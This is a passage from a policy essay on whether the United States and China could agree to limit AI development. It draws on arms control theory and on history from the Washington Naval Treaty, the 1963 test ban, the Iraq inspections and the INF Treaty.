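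Trachtenberg favors continuing to talk to Moscow and Beijing, as long as nobody mistakes the talks for a negotiation. He thinks the talks would probably uncover more disagreements than they resolved.

### When each side's safety frightens the other

Trachtenberg assumes that China arms to dominate. China may also arm because it is afraid, and the two motives can look the same from Washington. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. When one state tries to make itself safer, it makes its rival less safe, so both arm. Washington limits chip exports to protect its lead. Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold China down and invests heavily in its own chips, which Washington then takes as proof of Chinese ambition.

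The right response to a rival depends on whether it is acting out of fear or aggression. A government that can't tell takes a risk either way, because pressure makes a frightened rival more dangerous and restraint encourages an aggressive one.

Jervis (1978) showed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the severity of the dilemma depends on circumstances. States are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited, gain little by exploiting others, and gain a lot if both sides cooperate. Jervis identified two features of weapons and geography that affect those stakes: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together they produce four situations.

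| | Defence looks different from attack | Defence looks the same as attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defending is easier** | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | A mild dilemma: preparations cause alarm, but most states can still be secure |
| **Attacking is easier** | Aggression is tempting, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful | Most dangerous: every state has reason to arm first, and none can prove it means no harm |

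The safest case is a defence like a fortress, which protects its owner but cannot be used to attack a neighbour, as the neighbour can see. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. Jervis pointed out that missiles hidden in submarines were defensive in effect, because they could destroy cities in retaliation but were too inaccurate to disarm an enemy. A shield over one's own cities could be offensive, because it might let its owner attack without fear of a reply. This reasoning was part of the case for the ABM Treaty, but Trachtenberg rejects it as convoluted. Even experts on the same side of a rivalry can therefore disagree about which weapons are threatening.

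Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell from offensive ones. A model that finds security flaws lets its owner patch or exploit them, and a rival who sees only the model cannot know which the owner intends. It is still unsettled whether attack or defence will be easier. Some work is more clearly protective, such as guarding a lab against theft, testing whether models evade oversight, or repairing open-source software that both countries use. This may be why the former officials in Kimmel's survey were more hopeful about software repair than about most other topics.

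Jervis later concluded that the Cold War was at root a clash of social systems rather than a misunderstanding, and that it could not truly end until Soviet foreign policy changed. This is close to Trachtenberg's diagnosis. Yet the superpowers signed several agreements during that clash, so rivals with a real conflict can still agree to limits.

### Gestures a hostile state would not make

A government that wants restraint needs a way to prove it. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed costly reassurance, the idea that a gesture persuades only if a state with hostile aims would be unwilling to make it.

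Peaceful words fail that test because a government planning to exploit its rival would use the same ones. A gesture that requires a sacrifice can fail too, as the scores in the two games above show. Suppose that both countries are racing, and that some Chinese gesture would persuade the United States to hold back. If China wants mutual restraint, moving from a joint race to joint restraint raises its score from 2 to 4 in the stag hunt. If China wants to win, moving from a joint race to racing alone raises its score from 1 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. The hostile version of China therefore gains 4 points by being trusted, while the peaceful version gains only 2. If the gesture takes the same number of points from both versions, the hostile one would benefit from making any gesture that the peaceful one would be willing to make.

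The gesture therefore has to hurt a hostile state more than a peaceful one. In this example, a peaceful state must lose less than 2 by making it, and a hostile state more than 4. Giving up weapons that only an attacker needs is a good candidate. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could spare those tanks if it wanted only to defend itself, but it would have needed them to invade Western Europe.

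A gesture can also help without being conclusive. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing wants mutual restraint. A peaceful Beijing would certainly make the gesture, and a hostile one would make it as a bluff a quarter of the time. Out of 100 such cases, Washington would see the gesture 40 times from a peaceful Beijing and 15 times from a hostile one. After seeing it, Washington should raise its estimate to 40/55, or about 73%, which is just enough for restraint to make sense. If a hostile Beijing would bluff half the time, the estimate rises only to about 57%, and Washington should keep racing.

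Part of Kydd's theory also supports the fatalists. He argued that states learn about each other over time and are more likely to arrive at true beliefs than false ones. Long-lasting distrust is therefore some evidence that at least one side deserves it.

Most of the gestures discussed for AI are weak by this standard. Publishing safety tests is easy for any lab, including one that plans to ignore them. A lab that announces a pause just after a big training run gives up little. Selling China better chips would be a large sacrifice for an America bent on holding China back, but also for one that merely feared Chinese military AI, so Beijing would learn little from a refusal. Closing a programme to build self-improving models would be more informative, because a government racing for superintelligence would give up a great deal, while one that was mainly trying to spread useful AI through the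 economy, as Kyle Chan says Beijing is, would give up very little. The rival would still have to see that the programme had really closed.

### From Cuba to the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis is the classic example of a crisis soon followed by an agreement between enemies. It began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. After thirteen days on the edge of war, Nikita Khrushchev withdrew them. In return, President John F. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

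The two countries and Britain had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. For almost three years they also refrained from testing, though no treaty required it, until Moscow resumed in 1961. After the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev returned to the subject but could not agree on inspections. Instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered up to three inspections a year, and the Americans came down to seven. He considered even three a concession because he thought inspectors would spy.

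In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and spoke of its immense losses in the Second World War. He also announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would hold talks in Moscow, and that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Khrushchev told an American envoy that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and in early July he accepted a ban that left out underground tests, an idea he had turned down the year before. The Moscow talks took ten days. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

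Kennedy's pause was not very costly in Kydd's sense, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could have resumed at any time. The episode fits better with a method that the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed in 1962, in which one side announces a small step, takes it without waiting for a bargain, and goes further if the other side responds. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later described 1963 as an experiment in this method. But it is hard to tell how much the pause mattered, because Khrushchev had other reasons to want a deal with the West. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, and he was quarrelling with China.

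The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors. Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by promising to keep up a vigorous underground programme, and each superpower later exploded more bombs underground than it had in all its tests before 1963. The treaty did not limit missiles or warheads. France and China refused to sign it. China denounced it as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and tested its own first bomb in October 1964.

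So the negotiators, who still distrusted each other, banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and set aside those that could be policed only with trust or inspectors. Even so, the ban was worth having, because it ended almost all the fallout from the superpowers' tests. A similar AI agreement would cover only what outsiders can see, and might leave out the most dangerous work.

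Arms control may have needed the Cuban missile crisis. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the crisis to drive home the threat of nuclear war, and that nothing remotely comparable has happened to the great powers since. He doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control, including one in 1983, when Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise called Able Archer for preparations for an attack. Jiang Tianjiao suggests that a serious AI agreement might need an accident first. If Weisiger is right, a minor accident might not be enough.

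Weisiger also describes a problem for whichever side asks first. If it seems too eager, its rival may demand something in return, such as a concession on an unrelated dispute. The same logic could explain why Beijing didn't answer the American call during the balloon incident. The more importance Americans attach to a hotline, the more resolve Beijing can show by ignoring it.

### When politics changes at home

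Gray's paradox would be much less discouraging if states regularly reached agreements while relations were bad. Egel and Vaynman say that they do. Their main example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. They also list agreements from calmer periods, such as the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) in 1972. Examples like the INF Treaty show that agreements are possible in bad times, but the article doesn't show how common they are, because it gives no count of agreements signed in tense periods. A fair test would also have to include all the tense periods that produced no agreement.

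Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), comes closer to such a test. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only a little more common than wars between states. She counts demilitarized zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so the total overstates how often equal rivals have reached agreements. The dataset records who took part in each agreement and how much information the parties had to share, from self-reporting to inspections. It also includes pairs of states that reached no agreement.

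Vaynman's explanation starts with uncertainty, which political scientists usually associate with conflict. For example, a government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If the rival then gets a new leader or faces mass protests, that estimate might fall to 60%. The government still expects cheating, but a deal now has a reasonable chance of working, so it becomes worth trying with strict monitoring. Vaynman calls this route "risking."

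Friendlier states can reach an agreement by a different route, which she calls hedging. They may have relied on an informal understanding because each was confident of the other. When politics in one country becomes unpredictable, they write the understanding down and add some light reporting as insurance. In both cases, losing the old confidence can lead to an agreement even if nobody knows whether the new leader is better than the last one.

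In her 2014 doctoral thesis of the same name, Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between 1816 and 2007. Changes of leadership and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, even after she accounted for other influences. The amount of monitoring also depended on how the two states had got along before, as the theory predicts. But agreements are so rare that one could still be unlikely even after political change made it considerably more likely.

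The book's four case studies show how untidy this is in practice:

- **The INF Treaty.** In September 1987, Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel on the day he saw the Pope. They argued about how much verification to demand, and whether the new leaders in Moscow really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's own troubles, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two sides signed a treaty with intrusive inspections that December.
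- **Egypt and Israel.** Egypt had food riots in 1977, and the same year Israelis elected Menachem Begin, whose party had never governed before. The two countries made peace in 1979, with demilitarized zones between them.
- **India and Pakistan.** Elections had changed the government in both countries before they signed the Lahore Declaration in February 1999, during a modest thaw. Within months they were fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir.
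- **Iran.** Mass protests in 2009 came shortly before a proposed exchange of nuclear fuel, which fell through. The nuclear deal of 2015 followed the election of a new president in 2013.

The Iranian protests suggest a limit to the theory, since a government under pressure at home may be unable to deliver a deal even if its rivals are newly willing to try one. Gorbachev really was changing Soviet aims, so a follower of Gray could also argue that the INF treaty succeeded because the two countries were becoming less hostile. Vaynman would reply that Washington negotiated without knowing that Soviet aims were changing. Both could be right, since uncertainty may be enough to start a negotiation even if an agreement needs a real change of aims to last.

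Other research also casts doubt on the idea that rivalry rules out arms control. Tobias Risse used a new measure to compare how strongly states support arms control. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, he found that rivalry between two major powers increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of limits, and leaves their support roughly unchanged. Smaller states facing a major power become less supportive, because the stronger side can shape the terms. However, his study measures only support for arms control, and states that support it may still not sign an agreement.

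Vaynman's theory is not encouraging for AI at the moment. Xi has led China since 2012, so American officials have had a long time to settle their opinion of him. Beijing has more to be uncertain about, since American presidents change and Trump has wavered on AI guardrails. If Washington did become less sure of its view of Beijing, the theory predicts that two rivals this suspicious of each other would accept only a closely monitored deal. She expects modest agreements with little monitoring from states that already get along. Coe and Vaynman had argued earlier, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust, though such monitoring has its own dangers.

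### Does talk of a race create one?

The discussion so far has taken the rivals' beliefs about each other as given, but some researchers think Americans are creating the distrust themselves by describing AI as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, warned that the language of a race could do harm even if no race was under way, by making careful development look like a luxury and other countries look like threats. It could also start the race it described. In stag hunt terms, each speech about beating China makes Beijing think America is less likely to hold back. Racing then becomes the sensible choice for China, and its decision to race seems to prove the speech right.

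Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was thin and that American policy was being built on a story that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper he co-wrote, examines who has been promoting the story. Technology companies have used newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings to argue that the two countries are locked in a race that America must win at all costs. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The companies' interest in the story is a good reason to ask for evidence from China, though it doesn't make the story false.

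Critics doubt that words matter this much. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China would make an all-out effort to get it. If he is right, the technology itself creates the race. The Chinese government also announced a plan in 2017, before the current American enthusiasm for racing, to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese planners deciding how much to spend on chips probably pay more attention to American export controls than to speeches.

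Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, took a position between these two in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thought that military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race, but that competition could still push armed forces to use systems before they were safe.

Thorbecke notes that American AI leaders say they cannot slow down because of China, although the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT's release seems to have come from their American competitors. If she is right, calmer rhetoric about China would remove an excuse for racing but leave the main commercial reason in place.

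It is hard to test whether talk of an AI race has helped cause one. Chinese lab leaders now talk openly about self-improving models. That fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, but it would also fit if Chinese researchers had simply watched the technology improve. Evidence that Chinese officials changed their plans because of American rhetoric, rather than export controls or new models, would be more informative than further speeches from Silicon Valley. The rhetoric probably makes reassurance harder, because a president who has promised to win has to explain any restraint to voters.

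### Safety as containment

Distrust in Beijing also extends to the safety talks themselves. Thorbecke reports that before the September summit, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi had objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Washington had used national security to justify its blacklists and export controls, and Beijing could easily imagine it using AI safety in the same way.

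Beijing's suspicion is reasonable, since a freeze at today's levels of compute would preserve the American lead. The United States might propose such a freeze because it feared losing control of AI, or only because it wanted to stay ahead. By Kydd's test, Beijing can learn almost nothing from the proposal about which motive is behind it. China faced a similar proposal in 1963, when three countries that had already tested their bombs invited it to give up atmospheric testing.

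Americans, for their part, suspect that Chinese interest in safety is for show. There is some evidence against this. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Chinese and Western groups have also held a dozen unofficial discussions since 2023. But papers and discussions require little commitment, and they reveal more about researchers than about the party leadership. Matt Sheehan, whom Thorbecke quotes, expects that without better information, leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst" and believe that the other is sacrificing safety to win.

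Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a limit that applied to American labs first, such as Emily Otto's proposal to forbid any American lab to fully automate its research. If the United States were intent on containing China, it would be giving up what may be its best chance of pulling further ahead, whereas if it mainly feared losing control, it would be giving up something it already thought too dangerous to do. Accepting the limit could therefore persuade China that containment wasn't the aim, but only if China had some way of knowing that the labs had obeyed.

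## Checking a rival without exposing secrets

States can check on each other in two ways. Unilateral monitoring, such as satellites, spies and intercepted messages, needs no help from the other side. Cooperative monitoring, such as inspections and declarations, works only if the monitored state allows it. Arms controllers call the process of checking compliance "verification". Good enough monitoring removes the need for trust, so it is odd that arms control agreements are so rare.

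Coe and Vaynman built a theory to explain why arms control agreements are so rare. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. A state arms to get better terms from its rivals, by fighting them or by making them afraid to fight. But if two rivals could foresee where an arms race would leave them, they could agree to the resulting terms straight away and save the money. President Hoover, in his *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (1930), estimated that one naval treaty would save the world about $2.5 billion.

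Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control agreements are rare because of a transparency–security trade-off. Inspection good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. For example, someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because it doesn't explain why a state would refuse to prove it isn't building missiles by letting its rival look.

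### When satellites and spies are enough

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that can arm and one that monitors it. They are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in each round. A round goes like this:

1. The monitoring state either offers a division of the prize or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the game in conflict.
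2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring or stay closed. It then accepts the offer or rejects it, and a rejection also leads to conflict.
3. After accepting, the arming state decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out at once. If it fails, the state must invest again to get another chance.
4. The monitoring state may detect an investment that has not yet succeeded. It is more likely to do so if the arming state is open.

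Without a deal, the arming state invests and stays closed to inspectors, and its rival either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms build-up. Both sides know about the investment, so the arming state stays closed to protect everything else that inspectors might see.

In a deal without inspectors, the arming state promises not to invest and gets a more generous share of the prize in return. If its rival catches it cheating, both go back to behaving as if they had no deal. Such a deal is possible if and only if

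δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the discount factor, the value today of 1 in the next round.
- λ is the chance that a secret investment succeeds in any one round.
- τ is the chance per round that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war.
- k is the cost of investing for one round.
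- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons.
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is what the cheater stands to lose. The cheater loses its reward if the rival discovers the cheating, which happens if the investment succeeds, with probability λ, or if it fails but the rival still detects it, with probability τ(1 − λ). The reward can't exceed S, or the monitoring state would do better without the deal.

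Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes the prize worth 20 over all future rounds. An arms race would waste 4 of that, investing costs 0.2 a round, and success would improve the arming state's position by 12. If an investment has a 10% chance of success in each round, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 12, or 0.94. The expected loss is 3.8 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.94 when τ is about 0.16, so spies need to catch only about one violation in six each round. If the chance of success is 20%, the temptation rises to 2.08, and τ must be at least about 0.43.

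A state has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can arm faster or when the weapons would shift the balance of power more. For example, Coe and Vaynman say that holding a country skilled in nuclear technology to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few extra warheads matter less to a state that already has many. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is harder to monitor because legal activity can look like cheating. Coe and Vaynman expect limits on warships to be easier to check from outside than limits on equally powerful cyber weapons, which AI resembles more closely.

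The formula assumes that the monitoring state never mistakes innocent activity for cheating. Occasional false alarms would make little difference, but if they were frequent, a state would be punished for violations it hadn't committed and would have less reason to comply.

### When inspections reveal too much

If satellites and spies are not enough, inspectors can raise τ. In the model, if inspectors learn nothing else of military value, some level of inspection always makes a deal possible, even if the weapons would be decisive and the monitoring state would be slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, that state would be no worse prepared than without a deal, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime.

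This result assumes that rounds are short, so that little arming can succeed before the monitoring state learns of it. In the invented example, once an investment has more than a 35% chance of success in each round, even certain detection fails to deter it, because the arming state too often has the weapons before its rival finds out.

When inspectors do learn other secrets, the monitoring state may prefer exploiting them to keeping the deal. The arming state has an escape too, since it can expel the inspectors and arm openly. An agreement has to give each side at least as much as it could get from its best way out, which adds a further condition:

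1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitoring state could get by starting a conflict while its inspectors still had access. The left side adds M to the value of the current round and to what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors. The right side is everything the two states have to share, which is 20 in the example. If the left side is larger, no division of the prize will satisfy both states.

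Deterring cheating therefore requires a minimum level of openness, and the need for security sets a maximum. Suppose that an arms race would be worth 13 to the monitoring state and 3 to the arming state, that investments have a 20% chance of success, and that satellites alone detect 10% of violations each round. Inspectors would detect more, but each extra ten percentage points of detection also shifts part of the value of any conflict from the arming state to the monitoring state.

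| Value shifted per ten extra points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection the arming state can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 48% | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 59% | 46% | No |

The floor on detection rises down the table because a state that has learned its rival's secrets wants more for itself, so less is left to reward the rival for restraint. In the last row, no level of detection works, because anything below 59% invites cheating and anything above 46% invites attack. A deal would be possible if the weapons took longer to develop. If investments had only a 10% chance of success, inspectors who leaked secrets at the same rate could safely aim for any level of detection between 17% and 70%.

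Coe and Vaynman also worked out a version in which both states can arm and inspect each other. In that version, a deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either state. Both versions understate one risk of inspection. They assume that a state regains its old security as soon as it expels the inspectors, but real inspectors would remember what they had seen.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and on the country being inspected. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb takes only a small operation, which could be hidden at many military bases as ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on this step would need far more intrusive searches. Inspections are also safer for a country whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms and whose press already reports on most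 of its affairs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman think a deal without it might have been too dangerous for Iran to sign.

### Battleships but not bombers

The years between the world wars are a good test of the theory, because the same governments were negotiating over ships, aircraft and armies. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference of 1921–22 by proposing that nobody build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, and that the American, British and Japanese fleets keep to a ratio of 10:10:6.

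The Washington Naval Treaty followed in February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The three largest navies had to scrap some existing ships and others under construction. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties agreed not to start replacement capital ships until the end of 1936.

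Neither treaty sent inspectors into shipyards. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, so rivals had time to notice an illegal one and respond. The British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Spies might miss a little extra tonnage, but the Admiralty expected them to catch any large excess. The Washington treaty did require some reports, such as the date a party began building a warship for a country outside the treaty. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as cooperation, so by their own definition the treaty did not rely on unilateral monitoring alone.

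The same powers failed to limit air and land forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up at short notice. France would not accept limits without inspections. Officials knew inspections could work, because Allied inspectors had been watching German forces under the Treaty of Versailles, and both the British and the French thought the system effective. But Germany could not refuse those inspections because it had lost the war.

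Britain could refuse inspections, and its cabinet papers show why it would. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard." Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and it feared that inspections would show France how little the promise was worth. This problem is broader than the one in the model, where a secret hurts its owner only by helping the rival that inspects. American officials had the more conventional worry that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

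Coe and Vaynman mention one way around this problem in a footnote. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance, but the ban would have done enormous harm to ordinary life.

Coe and Vaynman found little sign in the conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones, which is another possible explanation for the pattern. Delegates did argue about which weapons were offensive, but each country said the ones it relied on most were defensive.

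Cruisers are a harder case for the theory. They were smaller than battleships, but still large and slow to build. The 1922 treaty capped their size and guns but not how many a navy could have. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes how the powers competed in cruisers of the maximum permitted size, and how France and Japan used the gap to make up for their inferiority in battleships. Britain and the United States failed to settle cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927, and limits came only with the London treaty of 1930. Cruisers had not become much easier to see by then. Good monitoring made an agreement possible, but the delay had more to do with how many cruisers each navy thought it needed.

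The system ended soon after Japanese delegates walked out of a later conference in London on 15 January 1936. The Los Angeles Times greeted the news with "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

### Saddam's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, says that Iraq had to declare its programmes and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors thought necessary, and that the Security Council tied lifting sanctions to Iraq's disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, UNSCOM, inspected the rest. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Investigators then found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its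 programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended.

Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors more to protect himself than to hide weapons. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Organization, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded him. The CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Nearly all the visits that Iraq blocked involved sites tied to his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

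Unilateral monitoring could not supply the missing information. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and outsiders learned important details only when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995 after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had exposed nothing except weapons work, Saddam could have let the inspectors search anywhere they liked, and there would have been no war.

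That last claim is too strong. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), uses recordings of Saddam's meetings to argue that Iraq stopped cooperating because cooperation never seemed to bring relief. In August 1991, after Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons, Saddam complained that the Americans had given it nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread." He later described his choice as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In 1998, two months after Iraq announced it would stop cooperating, Congress made regime change official policy.

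Pauly accepts that fears about Saddam's security played a part, especially from 1998. The two explanations also reinforced each other. After Kamil's defection, Iraq handed over many documents, which the CIA later judged a genuine attempt to come clean. But the disclosures convinced inspectors that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they asked to see more palaces and military sites. Those requests convinced the Iraqis that inspections were a cover for overthrowing Saddam.

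In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitored state benefits from restraint only if the monitoring state shares the surplus. They assume the monitoring state will share it whenever the deal leaves that state better off than conflict. By the late 1990s Washington was offering Iraq almost no share, and more openness could not have fixed that.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how new admissions about old weapons and continued denial both made sanctions relief less likely for Iraq. Iraqi leaders also struggled to control their own subordinates. In 1991, Iraq had destroyed many of the records that could have proved its disarmament, so even a leader with nothing to fear from inspectors would have had trouble producing the evidence.

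Historians also disagree about why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) sorts them into a security school, which stresses the fear of Iraqi weapons combined with terrorism, and a hegemony school, which thinks the aim was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the United States might have invaded even a fully inspected Iraq. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva sides with the security school, arguing that Washington mainly wanted to prevent a large and rapid shift of power towards a nuclear-armed Iraq. But even on that view, Washington may have decided to invade too early for inspections to change the decision. Saddam let inspectors back in after a Security Council resolution of November 2002. The following March, according to Pauly, President George W. Bush said privately, "if Saddam Hussein leaves,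 we'll go in anyway."

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that inspectors could never prove that Iraq had no secret programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion, at modest cost. This shows that enough access can settle the question, but the group was searching an occupied country whose ruler had fallen, and no government in power would have allowed that much access. Inspectors had less access before the invasion. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* still credits them with eliminating most of the prohibited weapons without full Iraqi cooperation, though they failed to convince Washington.

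### What satellites could count

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from early in the Cold War. In a 1951 study, CIA analysts concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but also expose more American secrets. They tried to work out which side would learn more by accident. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that inspectors needed access to military sites, but that any state still holding weapons would fear what they learned there. The same year, it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect.

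In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials were somewhat relieved. They thought they couldn't confirm Soviet compliance without access to weapons plants, but they had decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. One worry was that inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back into the atmosphere, would reveal how American missiles got past defences.

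Eight years later, in SALT I, the two countries did limit missile forces, and neither had to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. They also point out that the negotiators switched to counting launchers, because satellites could reliably see missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban had made a similar choice.

This one comparison cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from the effect of more equal forces, because both changed between 1964 and 1972. The freeze would have locked in a large American lead in missiles, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to reject it. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Washington also already had some ability to monitor Soviet forces by 1964, since American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960. The pictures later improved, and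 officials became more confident in them.

SALT I also involved some cooperation, with each side promising not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces from them. The promises revealed little beyond what the satellites were already recording, which may be why both sides could accept them.

### Redesigning inspections for the INF Treaty

Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. Coe and Vaynman divide the talks about these missiles into two rounds, from 1980 to 1983 and from 1985 to 1987.

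The United States wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere," with almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union objected that inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of weapons the treaty didn't cover. American officials then realized that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into American plants, where they might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because in theory the Soviets could have inspected a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA wanted to abandon on-site inspections entirely.

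The hardest technical problem was telling two Soviet missiles apart. The treaty would ban the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from the outside and came from the same factory. They had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes. Opening each canister would have shown which missile was inside, but it would also have shown the Americans how the legal one worked. American engineers instead developed a sensor called CargoScan, which used a type of X-ray at the factory exit to check the dimensions of the second stage. It showed whether a missile was banned and very little else. The Soviets still watched it closely, and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

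Soviet leaders had meanwhile begun to suspect that their generals were protecting themselves. In August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganized and "see all that shame." The civilians outvoted him. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies." By April 1987, Gorbachev was proposing more intrusive checks than the Americans would accept, though he may have been partly bluffing.

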